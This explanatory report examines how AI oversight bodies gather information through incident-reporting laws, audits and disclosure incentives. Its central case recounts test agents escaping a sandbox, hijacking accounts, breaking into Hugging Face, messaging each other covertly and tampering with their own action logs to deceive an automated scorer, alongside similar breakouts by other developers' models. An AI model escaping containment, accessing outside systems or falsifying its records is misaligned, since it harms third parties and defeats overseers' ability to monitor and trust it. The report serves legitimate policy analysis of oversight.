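# How AI oversight bodies get reliable information: incident reports, audits and channels for dissent

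## What does an AI oversight body need to know, and why can it not simply look?

AI oversight bodies are institutions charged with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence by supervising the companies that develop it and the systems they build. Some are state agencies or regulators, some are government laboratories that test models, and some are boards of directors or safety committees inside the companies. Most of their work is recent and concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's obligations for such models took effect in August 2025, and California enacted its own law, SB 53, the following month, though the US federal government has opposed state regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers that developers should write and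 publish safety frameworks, which are accounts of how they assess and manage severe risks.

Whatever their legal form, AI oversight bodies face information asymmetry, meaning that the company they oversee knows far more about its systems than they do. The test results, usage logs and internal messages that would show whether a model is dangerous belong to the company that built it.

### The bodies and their decisions

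California chose its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, to receive reports. Cal OES's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists two kinds of submission: reports of critical safety incidents, from developers or the public, and developers' periodic summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office's powers are modest. The legal archive AGORA reproduces the statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It requires the office to review incident reports from developers and allows it to pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must also produce an anonymised yearly summary. The Attorney General, not the office, handles penalties.

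The office cannot order a company to stop running a model. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's administration recommended in November 2026 that the state acquire that power for emergencies, along with state-set safety standards, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and wider incident reporting. A short statement of what happened is enough for an office that forwards reports, but one that may order a shutdown would need to know within hours where the model is running, what depends on it and whether the danger is real.

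The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It must judge whether a developer's account of its risks is sound and when to demand more information. According to a press release from the California State Senate, European developers disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California's SB 53 makes more of this material public. When disclosure is private, the agency's own staff have to catch any errors, without help from the researchers and journalists who could check published plans.

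Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, run their own experiments on models. They decide which abilities to test and what to tell ministers and developers about the results. A company's board makes the most immediate decisions, such as whether to hold back a release or end a line of research. It is also closest to the evidence, and directors can ask for almost anything. But they have to know what to ask for, and they usually hear about a problem from the managers responsible for it.

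### What they need to know

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists five things that governments cannot reliably determine about the models companies use internally: which systems exist, what they can do, how the company uses them, what goes wrong, and whether staff follow the stated safety procedures. The same list works for any model. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), gives an idea of the records that would settle each point.

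| What the body needs to know | Records that would help, adapted from Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which models exist | Descriptions of current and upcoming training runs: design, data, computing power |
| What the models can do | Results of internal and external safety tests; evidence of dangerous abilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks |
| How people use them | Present and planned applications; usage trends and statistics |
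| What has gone wrong | Incidents that caused harm, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not |
| Whether the company keeps its promises | Monitoring and auditing procedures, including occasions when these failed or staff did not adopt them |

These items are much less useful separately than together. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. An overseer who heard only of "three incidents" could not tell whether the rate was six runs in 141,006 or six in 600. To interpret a count of what has gone wrong, an overseer also needs to know how much the company was using the model, and for what.

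The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. A published safety framework describes what a company intends to do, but only internal records show what its staff did in a busy week before a launch. The most useful of these are records of failure.

### Why looking is difficult

Developers know more than outsiders about a model on public sale, but outsiders can still learn about it without the developer's permission. Customers complain, researchers probe the model for weaknesses, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper observe that all these sources are lost in internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before or without public release. Yet models in internal use can carry more risk than their public versions. Developers often run "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system change code, start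 training runs or direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of outside scrutiny with oversight in older industries: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

The claim that internal deployment generates no outside signals needs a small correction. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. Outsiders can therefore notice signs of an internal model, but in this case the sign was the damage from the break-in.

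A regulator that tries to demand the missing records faces what Kwon and Casper describe as a circular problem of jurisdiction. Normally a regulator establishes that a company falls under its authority, then compels disclosure, judges compliance and enforces the rules. With internal models, the regulator needs facts such as the computing power used in training to establish its authority, but it cannot compel the company to disclose them until it has done so.

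SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders can often estimate revenue, but the computing power behind an unreleased model is much harder to estimate. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law in late January 2026, and OpenAI was the only large one. Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's closest rivals, were not on the list, presumably because neither had published a figure that showed whether it had crossed the computing threshold.

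SB 53's duties apply whether or not the state has identified the company, so an honest developer will come forward. That leaves developers that are careless, unsure of their status or unwilling to come forward, and those are the ones a regulator would most like to find. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and the model, but Kwon and Casper note that officials would first have to know whom to ask. A company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the act, and officials would have no way to detect it unless an insider spoke up or the system got outside the company.

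New York's RAISE Act partly addresses this difficulty by requiring large developers to register and to renew the filing every two years. The register identifies the developers but not the models they run internally. California has taken a smaller step by requiring its Department of Technology to consider, in its annual recommendations for updating SB 53's definitions, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

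Even an oversight body with the authority to look would find it difficult. One reason is the volume of material. When Anthropic later widened its search for similar incidents, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which the company then had Claude review. Few public agencies could do the same. The models also keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools daily through February. By March it may be a substantially different system, though no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure. A body that investigates after the fact also depends on the records the company has kept. Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about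 escaping its controls.

An oversight body with access to a model can learn some things by testing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on August 4, 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute did not have to rely on Anthropic for this information, but such a test shows how a model behaves under the institute's conditions, not what the developer does with the same model internally.

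### The path of a signal

An oversight body relies on other people for most of what it knows, and the reporting process has several steps. First, a person or monitoring software detects an event. Someone recognises that the company ought to report it, and the company does. The oversight body then has to understand the report and act on it. Finally, the people who reported the event learn what came of their report and what to watch for next.

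Several of these steps failed visibly in 2026. Anthropic's incidents went undetected at first because neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew that a configuration error had connected the test machines to the internet. The evidence was on the partner's machines and in the company's logs the whole time.

OpenAI failed to recognize warning signs from its own agents. Its technical report describes how agents used an internal software repository in May 2026 to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, then compromised it in early July, causing an outage. An outage is hard to overlook, but it is easier to mistake for an ordinary fault. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds that agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*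 (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Recognizing a reportable event also requires a legal judgment about whether it meets the threshold for mandatory reporting. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) cites the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, as saying it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

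A report is of little use if the body that receives it does not analyse it or cannot act on it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that unless the state office analyses the quarterly summaries it gets under SB 53, they could become a formality that companies file even when nothing has changed. The foundation favours light regulation, but this concern does not depend on that position. Kolt and colleagues, who want more reporting, also hold that a recipient needs the technical competence to draw conclusions from a report, and the resources, legal authority and independence to respond.

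Losses along this path compound. Suppose, for illustration, that developers detect 60% of events, recognise half of those as reportable and report half of the ones they recognise, and that the oversight body understands 80% of the reports. The body then receives usable information about 12 in every 100 events (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12). The last column of the table shows the effect of raising the recognition rate from 50% to 100%.

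| Step | Share that passes | Events left | Events left if recognition doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Recognised as reportable | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| Reported | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Understood | 80% | 12 | 24 |

In this example, doubling the recognition rate doubles the yield without detecting any more events. Perfect detection would raise the yield only to 20, and perfect understanding only to 15, so a state that hired brilliant analysts and changed nothing else would gain three events in a hundred. The arithmetic assumes that the other rates stay the same, but they might not. A company made to recognise its embarrassing events may report a smaller share of them, and an office that receives twice as many reports may understand a smaller share of them.

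An overseer can tolerate missing most events if the reported ones resemble the unreported ones. Suppose that 20 of the 100 events are serious and 80 are minor. Twelve reports drawn at random would typically include two or three serious ones, so the overseer would estimate the share of serious events roughly correctly. But suppose that developers pass on a quarter of the minor events and only one in 20 of the serious ones. The overseer would then receive 21 reports, nearly twice as many, and only one would be serious. It would conclude that about 5% of events are serious when the true figure is 20%. Its estimate would be less accurate despite the additional reports, and it could not detect the error from the reports alone.

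### Trust but verify

The prevailing answer to these difficulties in American state law comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned in 2024. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which policy draws on developers' expertise but gives outsiders the means to check their claims. It argues partly from history, citing tobacco companies that suppressed independent research and energy companies that documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting critical data to the public. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They argue for independent assessment because a company has a conflict of interest whenever it is the main source of evidence about its own product.

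Researchers disagree about how far California has put "trust but verify" into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as an example of both: the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in the law. The statute's text supports Kwon and Casper on this point. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the emergency office receives summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data, so a false statement could easily go unnoticed. California has since begun to address this with new laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

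An overseer needs more than one source to verify anything, and five are available. Company reports cover the most information at the least public expense, but the company chooses what goes into them. In a third-party audit, an outsider with access to non-public information assesses the developer's claims, systems or practices. The body can also make its own observations, as in the British institute's tests, which don't rely on the developer's account but are limited by the body's access. The developer's employees see its daily practice and can report what the company has not, often at some risk to their careers. The body's own staff and advisers may notice that it has misread evidence it already holds, but this helps only if someone in charge is willing to listen.

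## What must AI developers report by law, and what do those laws miss?

AI laws rely most on company reports. To require them, a legislature must decide which events developers have to report, how soon and to whom. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all done so. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how much the choice of events matters.

### The duties side by side

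California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that they define the term identically. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the Californian definition, which covers four kinds of event:

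- Weight theft or tampering: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" comes true. The statute reserves this term for events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
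- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only deception is reportable before anyone gets hurt or a catastrophe occurs.

The EU AI Act, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets deadlines for makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report these incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report to the EU AI Office,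 and the Code of Practice for such models explains how.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation |
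| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Set by member states |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

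Illinois shares the American definition and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), will add annual independent audits from 2028.

Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, California's 24-hour rule applies when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk, so the event must already meet the definition of such an incident. If a model is about to cause its first injury, the rule applies only if the model has also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes.

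The penalty also has a gap. Every frontier developer must report, but the clause on fines covers only large ones, those above the law's revenue threshold. A smaller developer that failed to report would break the law without incurring that fine. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the nonprofit model evaluator METR, quotes the clause in full.

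The European reports must also be much more detailed than the Californian ones, with enough information to judge why an incident happened. A report to Cal OES must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. Signatories of the EU Code must provide a root cause analysis, the chain of events and the corrective measures they took or recommend. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days.

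California and EU law both have strong confidentiality protections. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES must weigh trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before passing the reports to other parts of government. Article 78 of the EU Act binds authorities to confidentiality, though it lets the Commission and member states share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws go further and restrict what officials may share from developers' assessments of their internal models. They argue that a surprising finding is of little use if it stays in an Illinois state agency and never reaches the federal officials who handle national security.

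The European duties apply on different dates. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on, until December 2027 for many systems. The duty for general-purpose models is already in force, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European threshold, 10^25 computing operations used in training, is a tenth of California's.

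The US federal government imposes no equivalent duty. Congress has not enacted the FRONTIER Act or the AI Incident Reporting Act, and the executive order on advanced models sets up only a voluntary framework. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer may then comply with that instead. A developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53.

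### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a difficult set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, programs that take many steps on their own towards a goal. OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to public products and meant to keep them off the internet. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The July 17 contact comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

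| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for one another and some forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
| July 9 | An agent takes over an outside customer's application on the cloud platform Modal |
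| July 11–13 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and extend their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the intrusion, announces it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to learn whether the breach affected its own data |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
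| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

Published accounts differ on nearly every date, mostly because they refer to different events. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), dates the escape to "around July 9". The memo predates OpenAI's full report, which changed that date to July 8 and revealed that an earlier escape had happened in May.

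The attack has two plausible starting dates. Fortune (2026), using Hugging Face's analysis, dates it to July 9 to 13, while Covino and colleagues give July 11 to 13. The longer period fits an attack that began with the agents' first foothold on an outside system, and the shorter one covers their time inside Hugging Face's servers. Both leave out the agents' probing of the site in May. Early coverage also understated how long the attack lasted. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described more than 17,000 automated actions "in a matter of hours". Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that it corrected the duration after publication. The California State Assembly's background paper for a legislative hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and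 the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), places the test in late July, but that was when OpenAI disclosed it.

It is harder to date when OpenAI detected the activity. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. Covino and colleagues date OpenAI's discovery to July 18 or 19, but part of the company had seen forbidden internet access about seven weeks earlier. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

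These differences would matter legally because SB 53's deadline runs from when a developer "discovers" the incident. If OpenAI discovered it on July 20, reports would have been due by July 23 under New York's 72-hour limit, July 25 under the Code's five-day limit, and August 4 in California. OpenAI's public statement came before all three deadlines. But if discovery includes one team seeing the incident, a Californian deadline for the May events would have passed by mid-June. SB 53's reporting section does not define discovery, so a company whose teams do not talk to each other might gain several weeks to report.

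### Why California found no duty to report

Whether SB 53 applied came up at a hearing in Sacramento on August 10. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". In September the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to make every cyber incident at an AI company reportable.

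Neither answer applied the definition of a critical safety incident to the facts. Bauer-Kahan took "threshold" to include the law's limits on computing power and revenue, but LawAI had listed OpenAI as a large frontier developer in January. The obstacle was more likely the definition, and each of its clauses can be checked against the facts.

The provision on weight theft or tampering plainly did not apply. Agents broke into OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, but nobody has reported an injury. SB 53's whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, has a wider definition. It covers any foundation model and counts property damage, but only if the damage results from access to a model's weights.

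The incident did not qualify as catastrophic harm either. The agents took credentials and some private data, which was costly to clean up, but the harm fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The term "loss of control" describes the incident better than any other in the statute. Agents acted for days outside the limits OpenAI had set, without its knowledge. But the clause also requires death or bodily injury. If the same agents had entered a hospital's network and a patient had come to harm, OpenAI would have had to report it. The duty to report therefore depended on which computers the agents reached, which was partly luck.

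That leaves deception, and here the state's answer is open to argument. The clause has three parts, which Arnold and Llerena examined in July.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July the two lawyers could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. By late August there was good evidence that they had. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents already had the answers to their tasks. Most of the agents' effort went into convincing an automated scorer that they had obtained those answers legitimately, and this included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". OpenAI could argue that a scorer marks a test and is not a control, but that argument is less convincing for the logs, because monitoring depends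 on accurate records of what agents did.

The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit *this* behaviour, meaning deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym measures hacking.

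Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest requirement to meet, because a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from mass casualties. However, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the risks of autonomous cyberattacks and of AI evading its developer's control, and the incident involved both. A reasonable official could decide either way, since the statute does not specify how large an increase must be to count as material.

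Three of the four categories therefore don't apply, because there was no death, injury or catastrophe, and whether the fourth applies depends on a contestable judgment. Cal OES's conclusion was defensible on August 10, but it is harder to defend after the reports of August 26. The evidence of log tampering came out 22 days after a Californian report would have been due, which shows the main defect in the clause. Arnold and Llerena argue that such laws require a developer to know, before it reports, the facts that a report is supposed to bring out.

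The deception clause is also easy to overlook. The Assembly's background paper omits it, describing the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The law's legislative findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe timely reports as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A definition that depends mostly on past injury serves that purpose poorly.

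Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it could be triggered in several ways. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 so it could be updated.

The European rules come closer to covering the break-in. The Code of Practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which applies even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have a substantial defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI describes the main model involved as an internal-only research prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part, copying some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act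 in July. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not suggest that a reporting law had required this.

### What the companies disclosed anyway

Snow acknowledged at the hearing that the state had learned of the year's incidents through voluntary public disclosure. Other companies disclosed incidents after Hugging Face did. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators that OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, and Anthropic published its three incidents on July 30. Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, had not needed to break out of anything because of the configuration error. The organisations it entered had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the test.

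One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models, however serious the harm. Guru suggested that legislators might need to lower the computing threshold, because less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

KQED warned in July that the silence of Google, Meta and other developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta then confirmed a similar case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google did the same in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

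Voluntary disclosure also lets companies choose which events to reveal. OpenAI published a lot about the Hugging Face incident, but Mission Local cites a Reuters report of an undisclosed incident in May, in which the company's agents hijacked a German website. Arnold and Llerena add that companies are penalized for openness under a voluntary system, because those that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, as KQED notes, but a developer whose model did the hacking has no similar duty to tell the public.

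### Where to set the threshold

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to press for wider reporting triggers. On August 3 its chief executive called for laws forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

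Covino and colleagues at IAPS concentrate on models in internal use. They propose a common standard for reporting these models' means, motives and opportunities to cause harm, and a protocol that sets out what an incident report contains, who receives it and when. They also suggest questions for Congress to put to the industry. One asks how often in the past year a model acted outside its authorised boundary, for example by escaping its test environment, obtaining credentials it was not issued or evading monitoring. This question would also work as a reporting trigger that doesn't require an injury and avoids the word "deception".

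The table applies the two approaches, on a plain reading of their wording, to events of 2026.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's August wording | Boundary test, adapted from IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent first reaches the internet, May | Probably not | Doubtful; no third party compromised by that step | Yes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| Agents take over a research cluster inside OpenAI, July | Only if the deception clause applies | No; the system is OpenAI's own | Yes |
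| Claude enters three organisations' systems | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's wording would have covered the events that embarrassed it in public but not the earlier ones. The company separately asked for stronger protection of internal systems, but that is a security requirement and would not make a company tell a regulator that the protection had failed. A report in late May about unauthorised internet access would have given California about six weeks' warning before the break-in, though Cal OES might not have acted on it, since it had no power to stop the tests.

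Events like the one in May are near misses. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report information that would change the government's view of the risk, including unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They reason that legislators can make many kinds of events reportable when each report is short, as it is under every state AI law, and can keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

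After the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and published its recommendations on November 18. Besides the wider incident reporting and shutdown power already mentioned, Newsom lists two proposals relevant to incidents like OpenAI's. Developers would have to draw up verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move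 quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

Of the arguments against wider reporting duties, the one about legal certainty deserves the most attention. A company that faces a $1 million fine should be able to tell in advance what it must report, and a count of deaths or dollars is at least easy to check. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists the RAISE Act among the country's ten worst kinds of AI law, a group it associates with "unclear reporting requirements" and mountains of paperwork.

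A narrow reporting duty can still be vague, as SB 53's deception clause is. That clause is the only part of the law that covers events before they cause harm. A duty to report any case where a model gained access to another organisation's system without permission would be wider but clearer, and a security engineer could apply it quickly. Arnold and Llerena prefer to ask whether information would change officials' understanding of the risk. This test is both wide and vague, and they would rely on an agency to write rules defining it. Those rules would have to change as officials learn, so developers would gain guidance but lose some predictability.

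A more practical objection is that regulators could receive too many reports. Models often try to get round restrictions, and Arnold and Llerena themselves cite a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged had become a report, Cal OES would have received 9,200 from one company. Incidents are also difficult to count. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could count the July events as one incident, several or hundreds, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an unsolved problem in their field.

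The objection is strongest against a duty to write a separate report on every attempt. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that need no rapid response, with similar cases grouped and made anonymous. For urgent events, a developer could send a brief notice at once and the details after it had dealt with the problem. Thousands of blocked attempts would then appear as a number in a quarterly summary, while a successful break-in would get its own report. Officials would need to set a minimum standard for monitoring, because a developer could otherwise keep its figures low by looking for attempts less carefully.

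Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established firms, because younger competitors would have to pay for safety staff and monitoring throughout development. OpenAI made much the same argument on behalf of small companies when it lobbied California for lighter rules in 2025. SB 53 largely avoids this problem, because few start-ups can afford enough computing power to cross its threshold. That protection would weaken if California lowered the threshold, as Guru suggested it might need to. Continuous monitoring of training is also much more expensive than an occasional report, so the objection applies more to OpenAI's request than to a wider definition of a reportable incident.

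The remaining worries are trade secrets and security. An early report might describe an unreleased model or an unrepaired software flaw. These are good reasons to keep reports out of public view, as SB 53 already does, and to leave technical details out of the first notice, but they are weaker reasons for not telling the regulator at all. Reporting to the regulator still carries some risk, because an office with detailed reports on every frontier developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers.

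## What makes organisations report their own failures?

Whether a company complies with a reporting duty depends partly on how the consequences of disclosure compare with the risk of keeping quiet. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses this choice for a person who has done something harmful and must decide whether to tell the authorities. In its model, the person confesses if the penalty for confessing is no greater than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the probability of being caught. Someone with a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine will therefore confess if the penalty for confessing is $100 or less.

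Kaplow and Shavell concluded that an authority should reduce the penalty for offenders who confess, so that it equals the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The expected penalty for offending stays the same, so the discount does not encourage offences, and inspectors save the cost of investigating people who have confessed. The scheme still needs inspectors, because people will confess only if they think they might otherwise pay the full penalty.

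### The cost of exposure

The basic model includes only official penalties. An AI developer also has to worry about exposure, which can mean lost customers, lawsuits, bad publicity and useful information for competitors. Call this cost k, and suppose for now that it is the same whether the company reports a failure or someone else finds it. If F is the penalty for concealment, the company gains by reporting when

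r + k < p(F + k)

Suppose exposure of a failure would cost a company $5 million, and a concealed failure has a 10% chance of coming to light. Reporting the failure carries no penalty, but concealing it carries a $1 million fine, the maximum in California, if it is discovered. Reporting then costs $5 million, while concealment costs an average of $600,000 (10% of $6 million), so a company that considered only money would stay silent.

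With the other figures unchanged, reporting would pay only if p exceeded 83%, F exceeded $45 million or k fell below about $110,000. The table shows some less extreme changes.

| Change from the base case | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $0.6 million | Conceal |
| Chance of discovery rises to 50% | $5 million | $3 million | Conceal |
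| Fine rises to $10 million | $5 million | $1.5 million | Conceal |
| Both of these | $5 million | $7.5 million | Report |
| Regulator keeps reports secret, so that exposure from a report costs $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $0.6 million | Report |

The last row drops the assumption that exposure costs a company the same whether it reports a failure itself or someone else discovers it. A confidential report to a regulator might do the company little harm, while a journalist's discovery of a cover-up would still cost it $5 million. Reporting is then cheaper than staying silent as long as the resulting exposure costs less than $600,000. Confidentiality can therefore make reporting worthwhile when a tenfold increase in the fine does not, but only if the company trusts the regulator to keep the report confidential.

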